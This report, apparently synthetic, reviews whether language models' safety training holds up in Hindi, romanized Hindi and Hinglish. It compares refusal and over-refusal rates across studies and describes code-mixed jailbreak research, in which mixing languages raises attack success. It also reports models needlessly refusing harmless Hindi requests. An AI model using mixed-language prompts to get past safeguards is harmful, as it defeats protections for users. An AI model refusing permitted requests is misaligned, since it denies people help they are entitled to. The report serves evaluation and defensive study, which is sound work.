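# Do safety behaviors trained in English hold up in Hindi and Hinglish?

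## What has to carry over from English, and to which kinds of Hindi?

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Developers train these models to decline harmful requests, avoid abusive language and answer truthfully, mostly using examples in English. Hindi has more speakers than any other language of India, and many of them type it in Latin letters or mix it with English, producing text that differs from both standard written Hindi and standard written English. Training doesn't guarantee that behavior learned from English examples will carry over to such text, so researchers have to measure whether it does.

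### How a model learns to refuse

Training has two main stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes an enormous quantity of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts its internal numbers to better predict each next piece of text. A component called the tokenizer splits the text into these pieces, and it tends to split Hindi into more pieces than equivalent English text. Most of a model's knowledge of Hindi grammar, Indian law or cricket comes from pretraining, and the mix of languages is whatever the data happens to contain. Pretraining doesn't specifically teach the model to refuse anything. If someone asks for a forged medical certificate, a model that has only been pretrained continues the text as similar texts on the web continued, which may well mean writing the certificate.

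Safety training comes afterwards. Developers usually begin with demonstrations, each of which pairs a request with the reply they want, and train the model to make replies of that kind more likely. Then a person, or another model that follows written rules, compares two replies to the same request and marks the better one, and further training pushes the model toward the preferred kind. *Code-Mixing and Code-Switching for Text in the LLM Era* (Gupta, Jayarao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on mixed-language text, explains that both steps matter in that field because a model learns how to mix two languages from demonstrations but learns which mixtures are good only from preference scores. Similarly, demonstrations show a model what a refusal looks like, and comparisons help it learn when to refuse.

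English dominates these examples mostly for practical reasons. Web text is easy to collect, whereas somebody has to write or check every safety example. Many large developers write their policies in English, work with reviewers who read English and can draw on public collections of English prompts. A Hindi example needs a reviewer who understands the policy and also knows the slang, the regional insults and the many ways of spelling them. Developers are also betting that refusals will transfer between languages. If a model represents the meaning of a Hindi request and its English translation in a similar way, a refusal it learned in one language should appear in the other without extra training. Gupta and colleagues are not optimistic about this, calling safeguards aligned on English data brittle and citing studies in which mixed-language prompts got past them.

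For safety training in English to work in Hindi, the model must recognize a harmful Hindi request as the kind it learned to decline, then refuse in Hindi, a language in which it may have seen very few refusals. It could recognize the request and still give a muddled reply, or be fluent in Hindi and miss the harm.

### Three behaviors and how each one fails

Refusal means declining a request that would help someone do harm. The obvious failure is compliance, where the model declines a request in English but helps with it in Hindi. The opposite failure is over-refusal, where the model declines a harmless request because something in it resembles a harmful one. This can happen in many ways in Hindi. For example, the verb *maarna* means both "to hit" and "to kill", and it appears in questions about mosquitoes as well as in threats. A model that handles context poorly may help with the threat,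 refuse the question about mosquitoes, or make both mistakes at different times. Some products also run a guard model, a separate classifier that screens the main model's inputs or outputs, so a product can behave differently from the model inside it.

Avoidance of toxicity covers both what a model writes and what it recognizes. A model fails in its writing when it produces a slur or joins a user in abusing a religious community. It fails at recognition when a moderator asks whether a comment is abusive and it misses a caste insult, or when it flags a plain description because it contains a word that can also be an insult.

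Honesty means giving true answers, admitting uncertainty and disagreeing with a user who is wrong. A model fails at this when it presents a folk remedy as established medicine, invents a government scheme, or agrees with a false claim because the user seems attached to it. A test needs to ask the same question in English and Hindi, because a wrong answer in Hindi points to a failure to carry over only if the model answers correctly in English. A model that is wrong in both languages lacks the knowledge, which is a different problem.

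### One question in four forms

"Hindi" is too coarse a label for what people type. *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a test set that mixes English with four Indian languages in Latin letters, gives a harmless question about a loan as an example of everyday usage. The table shows the paper's Hinglish sentence and English translation, along with the two forms of plain Hindi, which this report adds for comparison.

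| Form | The question |
|---|---|
| English | What do I have to do to get this loan? |
| Hindi in Devanagari, its native script | इस कर्ज़ के लिए मुझे क्या करना पड़ेगा? |
| Romanized Hindi (Hindi words in Latin letters) | Is karz ke liye mujhe kya karna padega? |
| Hinglish (Hindi and English mixed) | Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega? |

The last two rows differ in only two words. The Hinglish version has the English noun "loan" in place of *karz*, and the colloquial *yeh* where a school grammar would require *is*. The boundary between Hindi and Hinglish is also blurry, since many Hindi speakers regard "loan" as an ordinary Hindi word and would write it in Devanagari.

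Gupta and colleagues set out the terms linguists use for such sentences. The matrix language, here Hindi, supplies the grammatical frame, and the embedded language, here English, supplies individual words. Strictly speaking, code-switching is a change of language between sentences and code-mixing is a change within a clause, but many writers use the terms interchangeably. Safety studies mostly use "code-mixing" for any message that contains two or more languages. Speakers tend to switch at points where the word order of both languages fits, a regularity known as the equivalence constraint. "Hinglish" can mean anything from a Hindi sentence with a single English noun to a much more thorough blend. Das and colleagues built each of their test items at three intensities of mixing, with targets of 25, 50 and 75 percent.

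Devanagari has standard spellings, but romanized Hindi has none, and people write what they hear. *Karz* may also appear as *karj* or *qarz*, and *mujhe* as *muje*. *Padega* may appear as *parega* because its middle consonant is somewhere between an English d and an r. Those three words alone allow 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 versions of the loan question, all easy for a Hindi speaker to read. A test with one spelling per word would be easier than real chat. Das and colleagues deliberately left this kind of variation in their test set.

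Das and colleagues attribute this mixed writing to character limits, smartphone keyboards on which users type by sound, and convenience. They say it dominates South Asian digital text, which fits common experience but is not based on a count. But according to the same paper, large resources for training Indian-language models, such as IndicLLMSuite and Updesh, remain tied to native scripts, and open models made for India, such as Airavata and Sarvam-1, do worse on romanized text than in those scripts. Gupta and colleagues report that models trained specifically on mixed text can outperform much larger models without that training, so the shortage of such text matters.

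Developers get conflicting advice about which script to use. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, documentation for companies building on its Claude models, recommends native script over transliteration. Gupta and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite for languages in non-Latin scripts, arguing that Latin letters overlap more with an English-centered vocabulary. Their advice rests on a 2024 study of prompting for classification and labeling tasks, so the model maker's own advice is probably safer for a current chat model. Neither recommendation helps much with users' messages, because users will type in whichever script is easiest on their phones.

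### How many people this concerns

India's 2011 census is old but remains the standard source for speaker numbers. Census of India's *Language* (2018) reports that 528.3 million people, or 43.63 percent of the population, had Hindi as their mother tongue. Second- and third-language speakers bring the total to roughly 690 million. Only 322.2 million of the mother-tongue speakers named Hindi itself, however. The rest named other mother tongues that the census groups under Hindi, including Bhojpuri (50.6 million speakers), Rajasthani (25.8 million) and Chhattisgarhi (16.2 million). Good performance in textbook Hindi therefore doesn't show that a model can handle Bhojpuri.

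Most of these people did not know English. Swarajya magazine reported from the same census that only about 12 percent of Hindi speakers were bilingual and that some 32 million knew English. People who use chat assistants are surely more likely than average to know English, and people who aren't bilingual can still use English words such as "loan" in a sentence. Even so, most Hindi speakers can't work around a problem by asking again in English.

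The clearest user figures are for ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) announced on February 18 that India had more than 100 million weekly users. By November India ranked first in the world, with twice as many users as in January, according to Prabhjeet Singh, the company's managing director for India. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT’s Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026) covers the interview and notes that Singh gave neither a January baseline nor a new total. The statements therefore do not support doubling the February figure to 200 million. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI：印度反超美国，成 ChatGPT 最大消费者市场*, reported for the Chinese technology site DoNews that Singh also said most of India does not use English as its main language, so the company's real focus is Hindi and the regional languages. If that plan works, new users will rely on English less than current users do.

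The available user count for Google's assistant is global. Business Today's *Google's Gemini app makes history* (2026) reports one billion monthly users in August, which cannot be compared with OpenAI's weekly figure for a single country.

OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026), which covers only consumer accounts, reports that nearly two-thirds of Indian users' messages are unrelated to work. Of those, a little over 35 percent seek practical guidance and roughly 20 percent seek information. Users aged 18 to 24 send just under half of all messages. A good deal of the traffic is therefore young people asking for advice about their own lives, where a wrong answer or a needless refusal matters. The report breaks usage down by topic, age and likely gender, but not by language or script, so it gives no share for Hinglish. This limits what anyone can conclude from safety tests. If a model fails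 on 2 percent of requests in Devanagari and 6 percent in Hinglish, its overall failure rate for these users could be anywhere between the two, depending on the share of requests written in each.

### Why Hindi is a middle case

The best models now do nearly as well on general knowledge in Hindi as in English. Anthropic reports results on Global-MMLU, a translated multiple-choice exam in school and professional subjects, as a percentage of the same model's English score. Claude Fable 5.2 reaches 99.4 percent in Hindi. The smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 reaches 96.6 percent, against 98.1 in Spanish, 95.4 in Bengali and 87.0 in Yoruba. Hindi scores slightly below the big European languages and well above the weakest languages in the table. The differences between languages are wider in smaller models, which matters for any service that picks a small model to save money.

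These exam scores are for standard written Hindi, and they don't measure whether a model refuses what it should. But they suggest that if a strong model behaves worse in Devanagari Hindi than in English, the cause is probably not a general inability to understand Hindi. The shortage of Hindi safety examples becomes a more plausible explanation.

The census counted 37.5 million mother-tongue speakers of Odia and 43.7 million of Kannada, but neither language appears in Anthropic's table or in the test set by Das and colleagues, which covers Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati and Tamil. Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text or training data, however many people speak it. Hindi has far more of both than Odia or Kannada and far less than English. A good result in Hindi is therefore weak evidence that safety behaviors hold up in Odia or Kannada, and a bad result in Odia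 should not count against Hindi.

### The basic measures

Three rates recur throughout the research, and each is a simple fraction:

- refusal rate = harmful requests that the model declines ÷ all harmful requests in the test
- over-refusal rate = harmless requests that the model declines ÷ all harmless requests in the test
- attack success rate = harmful or adversarial prompts that draw an unsafe response ÷ all such prompts in the test

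A high refusal rate means little without the over-refusal rate, since a model that declines everything scores 100 percent on both. Attack success rate is the usual measure for jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model do what it was trained to refuse for safety. Human reviewers can decide which responses count as refusals and which as unsafe, but large tests more often use an LLM judge, a language model that labels other models' responses.

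The share of unsafe responses is often smaller than the share of harmful requests a model doesn't refuse, especially outside English. In an invented test of 200 harmful requests, a model refuses 190 in English and gives unsafe help on 10. In Hindi it refuses 160, gives unsafe help on 20, and answers the other 20 with something irrelevant or incomprehensible. A report on this test could accurately say either that the refusal rate fell by 15 percentage points, from 95 to 80 percent, or that the share of unsafe responses rose by only 5 points, from 5 to 10 percent.

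Attack success rates also depend on how many tries the attacker gets. Some tests allow one try per prompt, and others count a success if any of several tries works. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in k tries is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p at 5 percent and ten tries, the chance is about 40 percent. Two studies can therefore report very different rates for the same model, and English and Hindi rates are comparable only when the requests, the number of tries and the scoring rules are the same in both languages.

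## Does a model refuse a plainly harmful request in Hindi as often as in English?

The simplest test translates a set of harmful requests and counts the refusals in each language, without trying to get around the model's training. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) at BITS Pilani, an Indian engineering university, ran this test in October on English and five Indian languages. They mainly studied whether a note announcing a safety test makes models refuse more often, and found that it does. Their baseline condition has no such note, so it allows a fair comparison of plain refusal in Hindi and English.

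### The same 199 requests in six languages

Garg and colleagues drew harmful prompts at random from Toxic Matrix, part of a public collection that the research group AI4Bharat compiled for Indian languages. They translated the English versions with Anthropic's Claude Opus. Claude declined to translate one prompt into Hindi, so the team removed it from all six languages, which left 199. A separate program scored each translation for accuracy and fluency, and no Hindi translation scored low enough to need a second attempt. Native speakers checked a small sample, partly to confirm that the requests were still harmful.

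Four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, answered every prompt. They were Gemma-3-27B from Google, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-72B from Alibaba, and Sarvam-M, which the Indian company Sarvam built on a model from Mistral. In the baseline condition, the only text before the prompt was one sentence, in the same language as the prompt, describing the model as a helpful AI assistant. Each model gave one answer per prompt, with no random sampling.

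An LLM judge, Gemma-4-31B, then labeled each response as refusal, compliance or unusable. The judge received the prompt and the response, but not the model's name or the test condition. Garg and colleagues also describe it as blind to the language, but the language is evident from the text itself.

The LLM judge's Hindi labels look reliable. A native speaker reviewed 320 of them and agreed with 95.6 percent, for a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 (agreement corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect). The reviewer could see the judge's labels, which probably raised the agreement somewhat. A second LLM judge, from OpenAI, agreed with the first on 93.4 percent of Hindi responses and 95.1 percent of English ones.

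These are the shares of harmful requests that each model refused in the baseline condition, in percent:

| Model | English | Hindi | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 71.9 | 79.9 | +8.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 80.9 | 76.4 | −4.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 75.9 | 78.9 | +3.0 |
| Sarvam-M | 82.4 | 80.4 | −2.0 |
| Average | 77.8 | 78.9 | +1.1 |

Together, the four models refused about as often in Hindi (628 of 796 requests) as in English (619). A rate near 78 percent on 199 prompts has a margin of error of about six points, so the differences for the two Qwen models and Sarvam-M could easily be chance. Gemma's higher refusal rate in Hindi looks more reliable. When Garg and colleagues pooled the baseline with the four conditions that add a note, the difference between Hindi and English was statistically significant only for Gemma.

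A model that refuses equally often in both languages may still refuse too rarely. All four models failed to refuse roughly one in five harmful requests in Hindi, and Gemma, the worst in English, failed to refuse more than one in four in that language. Sarvam-M, the only one of the four built specifically for India, refused slightly less often in Hindi than in English, by just four prompts.

On average, the models refused less often in the other Indian languages, at 76.3 percent in Bengali, 75.1 in Kannada, 74.9 in Telugu and 70.0 in Tamil. Refusal rates varied widely between models in some of these languages. Gemma refused more than 90 percent of harmful requests in Telugu and Kannada, while both Qwen models refused only 64 to 67 percent. In Tamil, Qwen2.5-72B refused 59.8 percent, 16 points below its English rate.

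The Telugu refusal rates may also be too high. The native Telugu reviewer rejected 68 of the judge's 320 labels, and each time, the judge had recorded a refusal where the reviewer saw compliance. The Hindi result is better supported, but it doesn't extend to all of India's most widely spoken languages.

### Replies that neither refuse nor help

Garg and colleagues' judge counted a response as a refusal if it gave no substantive help, even if the model never declined. Under that rule, a model that misunderstands a harmful request in Hindi and rambles about something else is counted as refusing, just like one that recognizes the harm. In *Lost in Translation?*, Shukla, Sharma and colleagues (2026) separately checked whether the model refused and whether it produced something harmful. About half of the Hindi responses neither refused nor contained anything harmful.

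Shukla and colleagues' test set, CompositeHarm, contains 280 prompts in English, Hindi and four other Indian languages. Half come from AttaQ, which they describe as adversarial prompts that use devices such as role-play and indirect requests, so this half goes somewhat beyond plain requests. The other half come from MMSafetyBench and cover harms such as hate speech and misinformation in more realistic settings. The team translated the prompts by machine, and students fluent in each language checked and corrected the translations. The team then tested three open models, GPT-OSS 20B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and used a larger Llama model to judge the responses.

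The table gives the average for the three models, in percent. The last column is 100 minus the sum of the first two, so it is accurate only if no response was both a refusal and harmful.

| Language | Refused | Harmful response | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 39.3 | 4.7 | 56.0 |
| Hindi | 43.8 | 6.1 | 50.1 |
| Marathi | 40.7 | 10.4 | 48.9 |
| Assamese | 29.9 | 10.2 | 59.9 |
| Gujarati | 22.0 | 22.0 | 56.0 |
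| Kannada | 21.4 | 21.1 | 57.5 |

Again the models refused at least as often in Hindi as in English. They also gave harmful responses slightly more often in Hindi, but the difference is about a dozen responses out of 840, which could be chance. In Gujarati and Kannada, they gave harmful responses at more than four times the English rate and refused roughly half as often.

Shukla and colleagues are much more pessimistic, describing a complete collapse of safety in Indian languages, including Hindi. They compare their Hindi refusal rate of 43.8 percent with rates above 80 percent for English, French, German and Spanish, but those rates come from Derner and Batistič's study of other models. Shukla and colleagues call the comparison conceptual, and it can't support a claim about the effect of language. The right comparison is with their own English refusal rate of 39.3 percent, which is lower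 than the Hindi rate. The English rate of harmful responses is also 4.7 percent both in their own test and in the figures they take from the other study. This may be a coincidence, but it is a reason not to rely on the small difference between Hindi and English.

Some of the "neither" responses are evasive or off topic. In the paper's example, the model answered a request in Kannada for help with a phishing email by briefly describing the Kannada language and the silk and sandalwood of Karnataka. In the rest, the model wrote something harmful, and a separate filter blocked it before it reached the user. In both cases the model itself either did not detect the harm or did not act on it, so it is reasonable to count these responses as weaknesses.

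Shukla and colleagues argue that such responses are much less common in English, but they report a higher share in English (56 percent) than in Hindi (50 percent). The prompts are a more likely cause. MMSafetyBench was designed for models that process images as well as text, and a question written to accompany a picture may not look harmful on its own. Shukla and colleagues note that these prompts mostly led to hallucinated or misdirected responses and contributed little to either measure.

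This also weakens the study's main finding about which harmful requests models still refuse after translation. Shukla and colleagues report that harmful responses rose steeply in Indian languages for the AttaQ prompts and more gently for the MMSafetyBench ones. They attribute the difference to models recognizing concepts such as fraud or violence across languages, but manipulative sentence structures mainly in English. That is plausible, but the MMSafetyBench rate would also have had little room to change if those prompts rarely drew a clear refusal or a clearly harmful answer in any language. The paper gives no rates by type of harm, so readers cannot tell how large the difference was in Hindi, or whether there was one.

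One model, Qwen3-32B, appears in both studies. It refused 76.4 percent of harmful Hindi requests in Garg and colleagues' baseline, while Shukla and colleagues found a refusal rate mostly under 20 percent across their languages. The studies used different prompts and scoring rules, which together evidently matter far more than whether the request is in Hindi or English.

### Harmful requests to stronger models

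The open models in these two studies are well behind the current frontier. For the strongest models, the figures by language come from a developer's own tests. In April 2026, Anthropic published a breakdown by language in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a new model and the tests it ran. Anthropic tested single requests in seven languages, including Hindi, and also reported results for two earlier models.

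Anthropic measures the harmless response rate, the share of harmful requests where the response did not facilitate the harm. Both refusals and safe redirections count as successes. All three models did slightly better in Hindi than in English. Mythos Preview scored 98.06 percent in Hindi and 97.64 percent in English, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 99.32 and 98.00, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 99.59 and 98.37. These differences are small in percentage points but can be large relative to the failure rates. Opus 4.6 gave an unsafe response to 1.63 percent of harmful requests in English, about four times the 0.41 percent in Hindi.

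It is unclear why the models would do worse in English. They may be more cautious in Hindi, which would fit the results on harmless requests below. Or their Hindi answers may be less detailed. Anthropic's reviewers found that many failures in later Claude models were responses that declined the explicit request but then added too much practical information, and a shorter answer has less room for that. This second explanation is a guess, since Anthropic does not report response length by language. The card also gives no error margins for individual languages, and Anthropic calls the differences between languages minimal for Mythos Preview.

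More recent system cards don't give a separate rate for Hindi. In July, Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 in the same seven languages but reported only a combined rate. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, does the same. Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses to 94.67 percent of harmful requests when it ran without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a product places before the conversation. With the system prompt used on Claude.ai, the company's consumer service, the rate was 99.53 percent.

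A failure rate combined across languages puts only a loose limit on the Hindi rate. If each of the seven languages contributes the same number of prompts, a combined rate of 5.33 percent could, at the extreme, mean a rate of 37 percent in Hindi (7 × 5.33) and zero in the others. Nothing in the April results makes that likely. On Claude.ai, the same calculation gives a ceiling of about 3 percent for Hindi.

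Still, Fable 5.1's overall rate without a system prompt was lower than that of recent Claude models, mostly because of requests about illegal drugs. Unless Anthropic publishes the seven numbers, nobody outside the company can check whether the drop was the same in every language. The April breakdown is also seven months older than the newest models, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) dates to November 9. All of these figures are for Claude, so they are no evidence about ChatGPT or Gemini.

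### Needless refusals

The results for harmless requests are consistent, with models refusing more often in Hindi than in English. Garg and colleagues gave their four models 200 harmless prompts from Dolly-T, a set of general instructions already available in all six languages through machine translation. Anthropic's harmless prompts are harder because they touch on sensitive subjects while remaining appropriate to answer. The table gives over-refusal rates, in percent, from Garg and colleagues' baseline and Anthropic's April card. Because the prompts differ, only the comparison between the two languages within a row means much.

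| Model | English | Hindi |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 2.5 | 7.0 |
| Sarvam-M | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.39 | 1.11 |

Every model refused more harmless requests in Hindi than in English, usually two to three times as many. The four open models refused an average of 1.6 percent in English (13 of 800 prompts) and 4.3 percent in Hindi (34 of 800). When Garg and colleagues pooled all five conditions, the odds of refusal (refusals divided by non-refusals) were 2.7 to 4.5 times as high in Hindi as in English, and the difference was significant for each model. These multiples are imprecise because the models refused so few requests in English. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 refused harmless requests more often in Hindi than in any of the other six languages Anthropic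 tested.

The open models again did worse in at least one other Indian language than in Hindi, refusing 5.6 percent of harmless requests in Tamil, 5.9 in Bengali, 9.0 in Telugu and about 9.7 in Kannada. Gemma's very high refusal of harmful requests in Telugu and Kannada is less impressive because it also refused 12.5 and 14.5 percent of the harmless ones. In Hindi, Gemma refused 16 more harmful prompts than in English but only three more harmless ones, so general caution probably doesn't explain most of its higher refusal rate there.

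For someone writing in Hindi, the main difference from English is a greater chance that the model refuses a harmless request. Even a few percent matters because harmless requests vastly outnumber harmful ones in ordinary use. If 1 percent of 100,000 requests were harmful, the four open models, at their average rates, would fail to refuse about 222 of the 1,000 harmful requests in English and about 211 in Hindi. They would needlessly refuse about 1,600 of the 99,000 harmless requests in English and 4,200 in Hindi. The 1 percent is invented and real requests are not test prompts, but needless refusals would still account for most of the difference between the languages under most realistic assumptions.

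Poor translation might account for part of this gap. Garg and colleagues scored translation quality for the harmful prompts but not for the harmless ones, which an older system had translated. If a garbled prompt leads a model to ask what the user means, the judge may well label the response a refusal because it gives no substantive help. Real users don't write machine-translated Hindi, so the gap in a product could be smaller.

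Some refusals may also come from misunderstanding the Hindi. Across the five conditions, Qwen2.5-72B answered 10.2 percent of the harmful Hindi prompts in another language, which none of the other three models did. It also had the highest over-refusal rate in Hindi. Weak Hindi may therefore explain some of its apparent excess caution, but it can't fully explain that of Gemma or Sarvam-M.

The tendency to refuse harmless requests seems fixable. Without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 refused none of Anthropic's harmless requests in any language, including Hindi. On Claude.ai, it refused 0.34 percent across the seven languages. If each language had the same number of prompts and every refusal was in Hindi, the Hindi rate would be 2.4 percent. The instructions used on Claude.ai make the product safer but also somewhat more likely to refuse, and Anthropic has not published separate results for Hindi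 with those instructions.

### Plain Hindi since 2023

Early results were worse. *All Languages Matter*, the 2023 paper that introduced the multilingual test set XSafety, is among the papers Shukla and colleagues cite as evidence that safety training weakens the further a language is from English. XSafety includes Hindi and, like most later tests, relies on direct translation. Smaller open models still show the same general pattern in 2026, refusing less in Tamil and giving many more harmful responses in Gujarati and Kannada.

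Hindi no longer fits that pattern well. It belongs to a different branch of the same language family as English, and its grammar and script are very different, yet average refusal rates in both 2026 academic studies are slightly higher in Hindi than in English. In CompositeHarm, refusal rates also held up in Marathi, a close relative of Hindi written in the same script, but fell by about half in Gujarati, another relative. Distance from English is therefore at best a rough predictor of refusal rates. The 2023 and 2026 tests used different prompts and models, so they can't show how much of the change comes from more Hindi text in training, more safety examples or better models.

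Current evidence suggests that models refuse plainly harmful requests in standard written Hindi about as often as in English. This is based on eight comparisons: four open models tested individually in one study, the average of three open models in another, and three Claude models tested individually by their developer. Only Qwen3-32B and Sarvam-M refused less often in Hindi, and both differences could be due to chance. A developer working on standard written Hindi would probably do more good by reducing needless refusals than by looking for a weakness specific to Hindi on harmful requests. The open models failed to refuse a fifth of the harmful requests, which needs fixing in both languages.

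## What changes when Hindi and English are mixed, or Hindi is typed in Latin letters?

The plain-request tests used standard written Hindi, but many people don't type that way. In *Script Gap*, Khullar, Desai and colleagues (2025) studied questions that mothers, pregnant women and other caregivers sent over WhatsApp to an Indian maternal health nonprofit. They found that 83 percent of the Hindi messages were in Latin letters. The share may be different among ChatGPT users.

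### Mixing, script and spelling

A typical Hinglish message differs from standard written Hindi in its mixed vocabulary, Latin script and variable spelling. Each of these could affect refusal separately. An English word for something dangerous might help a model recognize a harmful request, since most safety examples are in English, but an odd spelling of the Hindi word might make the request harder to recognize.

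Hindi typed in Latin letters may contain no English, and text that mixes Hindi and English can include Devanagari. According to *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?* (2026), people chatting casually in Hinglish mostly use Latin letters, but models asked to produce Hinglish often include Devanagari. A test set written by a model may therefore look quite unlike real chat.

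To find out which change matters, a researcher would write the same harmful request in English, Devanagari Hindi, romanized Hindi with common spellings, Hinglish with those same spellings, and Hinglish with rarer ones. Each version after the Devanagari one would differ from the previous version in only one way. Studies of refusal usually skip the middle versions and compare English directly with a mixture, so a worse result could come from the mixing or simply from the presence of another language.

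One study of factual answers does include plain Hindi, and it found almost no difference between Hindi and Hinglish. In *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026), Llama-3.1 gave faithful answers 86.4 percent of the time in English, 24.2 percent in Hindi and 24.4 percent in Hinglish. Refusal may not follow the same pattern, but comparing only English and Hinglish can be misleading. Here it would have made the whole drop look like an effect of mixing.

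### The first tests combined up to ten languages

*Code-Switching Red-Teaming* (Yoo, Yang and Lee, preprint 2024, final version 2025) was the first systematic test of safety with mixed-language prompts. The team took 315 harmful prompts, each already available in ten languages, and combined the ten versions of each into a single mixed prompt. The languages were English, Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean, Thai, Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. Hindi was not among them, but the team included it in a separate check of whether models understood harmless questions.

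The table gives attack success rates, in percent, as judged by GPT-4o.

| Model | English | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 15.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 26.0 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 16.3 | 33.6 |
| Qwen 1.5 (7B) | 20.5 | 46.7 |
| Mistral (7B) | 18.1 | 43.2 |

The rate roughly doubled, or slightly more than doubled, for every model. Yoo and colleagues' headline claim is a 46.7 percent increase over English, which doesn't match any of these rows. The figure matches Qwen's success rate on the mixed prompts, which may be a coincidence. Yoo and colleagues suspect that Claude's rates are low because it had already been trained on some of the same prompts, many of which came from a public Anthropic collection.

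These prompts are very different from Hinglish, since the average one contained about eight languages. Models often failed to understand them. GPT-4o gave a relevant response to 89 percent of the English prompts but only 67 percent of the mixed ones. Its refusal rate fell by 45 percentage points, from 99 to 54 percent, while its rate of unsafe responses rose by only 12 percentage points. Much of the drop in refusals must therefore have come from confusion rather than harmful help.

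Yoo and colleagues then tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 on 160,965 prompts covering every possible combination of two, four, six, eight or ten languages. Attack success rose with the number of languages, and also when more of them were low-resource. Prompts in two languages, the closest case to Hinglish, still succeeded more often than prompts in one. But only 9 of the 45 possible pairs included English, and results from a pair such as Swahili and Javanese are weak evidence about Hinglish.

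### Hindi with English

*Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations* (Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues, May 2025) provides the main evidence on Hindi. It compared English prompts with versions that mixed English with Hindi or one of nine other languages. In each mixed prompt, the non-English language supplied the grammar and about 60 percent of the words. This is much closer to Hinglish than a blend of eight languages is. The paper's Hindi examples are in Latin letters.

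The team used two test sets. The generic set has 814 prompts about harms that most cultures recognize, such as extremism and political corruption. The local set has about 30 prompts for each culture on subjects that are sensitive there, including caste discrimination for Hindi. The team tested three small open models and had GPT-4o decide whether each response was harmful, instructing it to consider cultural respect and neutrality as well as safety.

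The table shows attack success rates in percent, for the Hindi prompts and for the average of all ten languages.

| Test set and model | Hindi set, in English | Hindi set, in Hinglish | Ten-language average, in English | Ten-language average, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, Phi (4B) | 5.4 | 74.2 | 9.2 | 67.6 |
| Generic, Mistral (7B) | 18.9 | 73.1 | 18.2 | 72.1 |
| Generic, Llama-3.1 (8B) | 39.2 | 65.3 | 27.8 | 49.1 |
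| Local, Phi (4B) | 45.0 | 72.2 | 36.6 | 68.7 |
| Local, Mistral (7B) | 75.0 | 86.3 | 74.2 | 84.7 |
| Local, Llama-3.1 (8B) | 80.0 | 93.1 | 74.8 | 84.1 |

Llama failed on 93.1 percent of the local prompts in Hinglish, but it also failed on 80 percent of them in English, so mixing the languages can't explain most of that failure. The English failure rates are probably high because of the kind of prompt. Several of the paper's examples are loaded questions, which assume that immigrants or slum dwellers are harmful and ask the model to explain how. A model can easily accept that premise without recognizing anything to refuse.

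The same Llama model gave few unsafe responses to more conventional harmful requests. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), it gave none to 75 such requests in English, and between five and eight in each of five other languages, including Hindi. That test used plain translations, without mixing languages. The 93 percent figure therefore describes how Llama handles prejudiced questions about Indian society, not the chance that it will help a Hinglish speaker commit a crime.

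Attack success rose in all 30 comparisons on the generic set (three models in ten languages) and in 29 of 30 on the local set, but the size of the increase is less certain. The local set has only about 30 Hindi prompts, so an 80 percent success rate has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, and Llama's 13-point rise, taken alone, could be chance. Native Hindi speakers also disagreed with GPT-4o's labels on 16.7 percent of a sample of responses to mixed prompts.

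The paper also reports a harmful response rate of 93.14 percent for the mixed prompts, which would be impossible if 30 prompts each drew one response, since 28 harmful responses would give 93.3 percent and 27 would give 90. It takes at least 102 responses to produce that rate. The English rates for the same set are exactly 45, 75 and 80 percent, which could come from as few as 20 responses. Banerjee and colleagues may have collected several responses to each mixed prompt and averaged them, but then the mixed and English rates don't measure quite the same thing.

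The rise also appears in German, which uses Latin letters and has plenty of training data. Phi's generic rate went from 8 percent in English to 84 percent when German was mixed in, a larger jump than for Hindi. Neither a shortage of Hindi data nor a difference in script can explain that jump. Banerjee and colleagues think harmful words have less influence on the response when the sentence around them is mixed. The way the team produced or scored the mixed prompts could also have raised the rates in every language. The study didn't test plain Hindi or plain German, which would help to decide between these explanations.

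### Smaller effects in later tests

Later studies mostly haven't found large jumps in attack success, which suggests that mixing a European language with English was not enough by itself to raise it from 8 to 84 percent.

*SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) tested spoken prompts in June on nine models that accept audio, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The prompts were in English, French, German, Italian and Spanish, so the results don't directly show how models handle spoken Hindi. The team translated 100 harmful prompts, mixed the languages in pairs and turned the prompts into synthetic speech, which native speakers checked. An LLM judge sorted the responses into refusals, off-topic replies and jailbreaks.

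On average, 16.39 percent of prompts in a single language succeeded, against 17.01 percent of prompts that mixed English with another language. The difference of 0.62 percentage points, based on about 4,500 single-language responses and about 3,600 mixed ones, could easily be chance. With English in the mixture, the success rate rose in six models and fell in three, although Ceccatelli and colleagues write that mixing consistently made all the models less safe. Prompts that mixed two languages other than English succeeded more often, at 20.92 percent. The paper's significance test is for the fall in refusals on those prompts.

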